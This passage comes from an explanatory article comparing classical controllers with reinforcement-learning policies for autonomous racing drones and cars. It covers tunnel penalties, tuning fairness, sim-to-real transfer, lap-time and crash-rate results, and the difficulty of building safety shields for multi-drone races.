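The proof does not cover the actual flights. As with predictive safety filters, a slow solver or a small model error can leave the controller without a valid plan, so the developers replaced the hard limit with a penalty,

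log(1 + exp(−100h))

where h is the distance to the tunnel wall in metres, positive inside. Before any further weighting, the penalty is 0.007 at 5 cm inside the wall, 0.69 at the wall and 5 at 5 cm outside. It rises steeply but, like any finite penalty, does not rule out a violation. The developers maintain that this change has no practical effect on safety. Their results are consistent with that, but a good flight record is weaker evidence than the theorem they gave up.

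On the same track, the real drone completed ten flights of three laps each without a crash, averaging 5.38 s per lap, almost the same as the 5.35 s of Song and colleagues' policy. The reliability comparison is less certain, because a controller that succeeds 85% of the time would complete ten flights in a row about 20% of the time.

Better tuning explains part of the improvement. The developers set the weights with an automatic search over 600 simulated flights. With these weights, even contouring control without a tunnel completed every test lap in a realistic simulator. Song and colleagues had measured 20% in a simulator of the same type. The conditions were not equal, since the developers tuned the controller in the realistic simulator, while Song and colleagues had trained their policy only with the simple model. On the real drone, the version without a tunnel still failed in about 40%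 of tests, so the tunnel also seems to matter.

These results support a modified form of Song and colleagues' conclusion. A loose reference works better than a strict one when the model is wrong, but a classical controller can use a loose reference too. The classical controller's developers concede that RL requires much less engineering. They had to fit an aerodynamic model to flight data, compensate for delays, and translate the optimizer's output into commands for the drone's onboard controller.

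### What happens with equal tuning

Kunapuli and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons unintentionally favoured RL. Researchers trained the policy on the test task but tuned the classical controller by hand, often while the drone was hovering, and left out its feedforward terms. In their own study, Kunapuli and colleagues gave the RL policy and a geometric controller the same objective, the same training trajectories, and access to the next ten points of the reference. An automatic search chose the geometric controller's eight gains, while RL trained a network with 275,717 parameters.

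The next table shows how much each handicap increases the geometric controller's error. The vehicle is a simulated quadrotor with a rigid arm, and the error is the root-mean-square distance between the end of the arm and its reference.

| Geometric controller | Position error (m) |
|---|---|
| Automatic tuning on the test task, with feedforward | 0.136 |
| Automatic tuning for hovering, with feedforward | 0.153 |
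| Manual tuning on the test task, with feedforward | 0.167 |
| Automatic tuning on the test task, no feedforward | 0.318 |

The best RL policy had an error of 0.118 m, so a study that gave only RL information about the upcoming reference would have reported an almost three-to-one advantage for RL. RL also depends on this information, and the policy's error rose to 0.406 m without it.

On a plain quadrotor, the average tracking error over 1,000 simulated trials was 0.119 m for RL and 0.158 m for geometric control. Each coordinate of the reference could oscillate with an amplitude of up to 2 m at up to 3 rad/s, which requires as much as 2 × 3² = 18 m/s² along a single axis, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. The drone also started up to 0.5 m from the reference in each direction. RL removed this initial error faster but left a small offset, whereas the geometric controller's typical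 error continued to fall towards zero. A longer test would therefore shift the averages in favour of geometric control.

Geometric control was also less consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m across trials against 0.05 m for RL. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control scores better on the common objective, but in their results it does so only on the vehicle with the arm (13.8 against 13.6 out of 15). On the plain quadrotor, RL scored 14.2 and geometric control 13.4.

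RL's faster response matters when a drone has no time to settle. In a ball-catching test, the researchers varied how much time the arm-equipped drone had to reach the ball.

| Time available (s) | RL catches | Geometric control catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 65% | 30% |
| 1.09 | 100% | 37% |
| 1.53 | 100% | 49% |
| 1.99 | 99% | 97% |

The researchers suspect that the geometric controller responds slowly because of its two-loop structure, which first computes a desired acceleration and then tilts the drone to produce it. The controller also observes the vehicle's centre of mass instead of the end of the arm, but this seems less likely to be the cause, because a second policy with the same limitation still caught 75% of the balls at 1.09 s.

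The RL policy transferred worse than the geometric controller to a more realistic motor model. The policy was trained, and the controller tuned, on a simple model in which thrust changes instantly. The realistic model includes the time a motor needs to change speed and its maximum output. On it, the policy had an error of 0.856 m, compared with 0.234 m for the controller. The researchers think the policy had learned to switch between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. When the policy was trained and the controller tuned on the realistic model instead, the errors fell to 0.164 m for RL and 0.183 m for geometric control.

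This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, whose policy learned on a simple model and flew a real drone, but the two policies had different outputs. Song and colleagues' policy commands thrust and turning rates, and a faster onboard controller computes the motor commands. The policy in Kunapuli and colleagues' study commands torques directly, so it has to account for the motors' behavior itself. Song and colleagues also measured the real drone's delay and included it in training, along with random changes to thrust and drag.

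Kunapuli and colleagues also tested random variations of 20% in mass, inertia and thrust. A policy trained with this variation had an error of 0.119 m, compared with 0.161 m for a geometric controller tuned with it. When they doubled the variation in training but not in the test, the policy's error fell slightly to 0.113 m, while the geometric controller's rose to 0.216 m. One set of eight gains apparently cannot suit such a wide range of vehicles. All of these results come from simulation, so they are better evidence of the controllers' relative strengths than of how either would perform on a real vehicle.

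### Racing cars

For small racing cars, the evidence initially seems to favour the classical approach. Evans and colleagues simulated one-tenth-scale cars on scaled-down copies of four Formula 1 circuits. Their classical planner chooses the line within the track that minimizes the sum of squared curvatures, then calculates the highest speed the tyres allow at each point. A pure pursuit controller follows this line by steering towards a point a short distance ahead. The table gives average lap times in seconds.

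| Circuit | Planned line with pure pursuit | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 16.79 | 16.87 | 19.94 |
| Spain | 35.92 | 39.13 | 46.37 |
| Great Britain | 31.24 | 35.40 | 40.22 |
| Monaco | 28.08 | 31.53 | 34.93 |

RL took 19% to 29% longer than the planned line. But the two classical controllers had a map and the car's exact position, while the policy had only its speed and laser distance readings. The training reward also limited what RL could achieve. It was

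1 − |policy's action − classical planner's action|

so the policy earned most by copying the planner, and driving faster than the planner would have lowered its score. A reward for progress along the track, similar to the one that worked for drones, gave much worse results here. Each policy trained for only 50,000 steps, or about half an hour of driving at 25 decisions per second, which may have been too little to learn from progress alone.

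The benchmark is more informative about the two classical methods. When the researchers replaced the exact position with an estimate from the laser scanner, the car tracking the planned line still completed laps in Austria at every level of tyre grip they tried, from 0.5 to 1.0. Contouring control did so only up to 0.6, because it drove faster at low grip and had less room for position errors. Contouring control was the more robust of the two in Song and colleagues' experiment, but in both cases the controller that operated closer to the machine's limits failed first.

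Classical control also works on full-size racing cars. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (Raji, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) reports an autonomous lap of the Yas Marina circuit in 58.76 s, 2.1% slower than the 57.57 s set by a former Formula 1 driver in the same car with the same set-up. A predictive planner computes the next six seconds of driving 20 times a second, and a predictive controller with the same vehicle model follows the plan at 100 Hz. The planner normally starts from its own previous plan, because starting from the measured state would hide the controller's tracking error. On the fastest lap the lateral error stayed within 0.4 m, except at a bump that the model did not include, where it reached about 0.6 m.

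When the reference is unsuitable, the controller temporarily follows it less closely. It compares the slip angles of the front and rear tyres to detect when the rear is sliding out, then gives less weight to lateral error and smooth steering, and more to heading and stability. In one example, 0.04 s after the switch, the planned countersteering had grown from 0.017 to 0.11 rad, and the predicted lateral error had increased from 0.74 to 0.94 m. In a real slide in the first corner, the car reached a sideslip angle of about 13 degrees and recovered within a few tens of metres.

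The researchers gave a tracking controller some of the freedom that Song and colleagues attribute to RL, but they had to anticipate the situation and choose the weights themselves. They did not test a learned policy, so the result does not show that classical control would beat RL in this car. The lap time comes from a single best lap, and the controller treats the edges of the track as soft limits, so there is no proof that the car will stay on the track.

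### Choosing between them

| | Geometric control | Predictive tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to correct large errors | Fastest with an exact model, slower with a safe reserve | Close to RL with a tunnel and good tuning | Fastest average lap on the real racing drone |
| Accuracy | No lasting error with an exact model | Lower tracking cost than RL | Depends on the weights | Quick correction, small lasting error |
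| Robustness | Moderate loss when motors differ from the model | Poor without a reserve | Sensitive to weights and position errors | Good if training covers the real dynamics, otherwise poor |
| Proof | Convergence, under ideal conditions | Limits hold, with tightening and a terminal set | Limits hold, with a hard tunnel and a terminal set | None without a shield or a capped residual policy |
| Computation during the run | A few formulas | An optimization at every step | An optimization at every step | One pass through a network |
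| Preparation | Eight gains | Cost weights, and hours for a minimum-time drone plan | Cost weights, often with tests on the track | Training in 10 to 30 minutes, plus a simulator and a reward |

The entries come from different machines and tracks, so small differences between columns mean little. The training times are for a single drone in simulation and exclude the work of measuring the real machine and finding a reward that produces the desired behaviour.

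Classical controllers are the obvious choice for a slow corridor robot that must keep clear of a wall. A learned policy's faster recovery helps little in this case, and a simple feedback law already comes with a tube that bounds how far the robot can stray from its path. RL becomes more attractive when the machine must operate near its limits or when the task is hard to express as a path. Catching a ball and racing against opponents are examples.

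### Racing without a shield

Most RL racing policies have no shield. Evans and colleagues list several small-car projects in which a supervisor blocks unsafe commands, but neither the policy in their own benchmark nor Song and colleagues' drone policy has one. Both policies learned to avoid crashes from rewards and penalties alone.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same approach to several drones on one track. Their policy practised against earlier versions of itself and against other policies, including some that ignore their rivals completely. Besides rewarding progress and rank, the researchers penalize collisions and also penalize the policy for flying within 0.2 m of another drone. With d for the distance in metres and v for the speed, the proximity penalty is

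(0.01|v| + 1) · exp(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1)

At 20 m/s, the penalty is only 0.04 points at 0.15 m but 0.6 points at 0.11 m. If two drones approach each other at 5 m/s, they cross the whole penalty zone in 0.02 s, or one control step. The policy therefore has to learn to avoid a rival before the penalty starts. The researchers found signs of this in the network that estimates future reward, whose estimates were low both next to other drones and ahead of them, along their direction of flight.

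In 64,000 simulated races with four drones each, policies that had trained alone averaged 4.93 s per lap but failed to finish most races. The new policy averaged 4.96 s per lap and had the highest completion rate of the five types tested. In a separate test, the researchers raced identical copies of each policy in groups of up to eight. The average crash rate across group sizes was 78% for the policies that had trained alone and 23% for the new one.

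The new policy also flew real drones at up to 22 m/s. In races with four autonomous drones, they completed 91% of the distance on average. This average can hide crashes, because a drone that crashes near the end has still completed most of the distance. Each drone had 21 gates to pass, and the twelve entries missed 23 in total, so at least two failed to finish. In races between three autonomous drones and a five-time Swiss champion, the drones completed 92% of the distance and the pilot 58%. The pilot reported that falling behind early led him to take more risks. He relied on a video feed, while the policy had the positions and velocities of all drones from motion capture.

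Geles and colleagues think their work could lead to systems that are "safe by design rather than by restriction". Their results show that experience with varied opponents makes a policy much safer, but a 23% crash rate is far higher than people nearby would accept. When the researchers increased the weight of the proximity penalty, the drones crashed less and flew more slowly.

A shield for such races would be hard to build. The drones' maximum thrust is 6.5 times their weight, which allows a horizontal deceleration of about 63 m/s². Even if it could tilt instantly, a drone flying at 22 m/s would need 22²/(2 × 63) ≈ 3.8 m to stop, but the racers start only 1 m apart. A shield that allowed for any possible manoeuvre by a rival would keep the drones too far apart to race. Shielding is more promising for fixed gates, because a tunnel already defines where the drone may fly. A predictive safety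 filter could check an RL policy's commands against that tunnel, but none of these racing experiments tested that combination.
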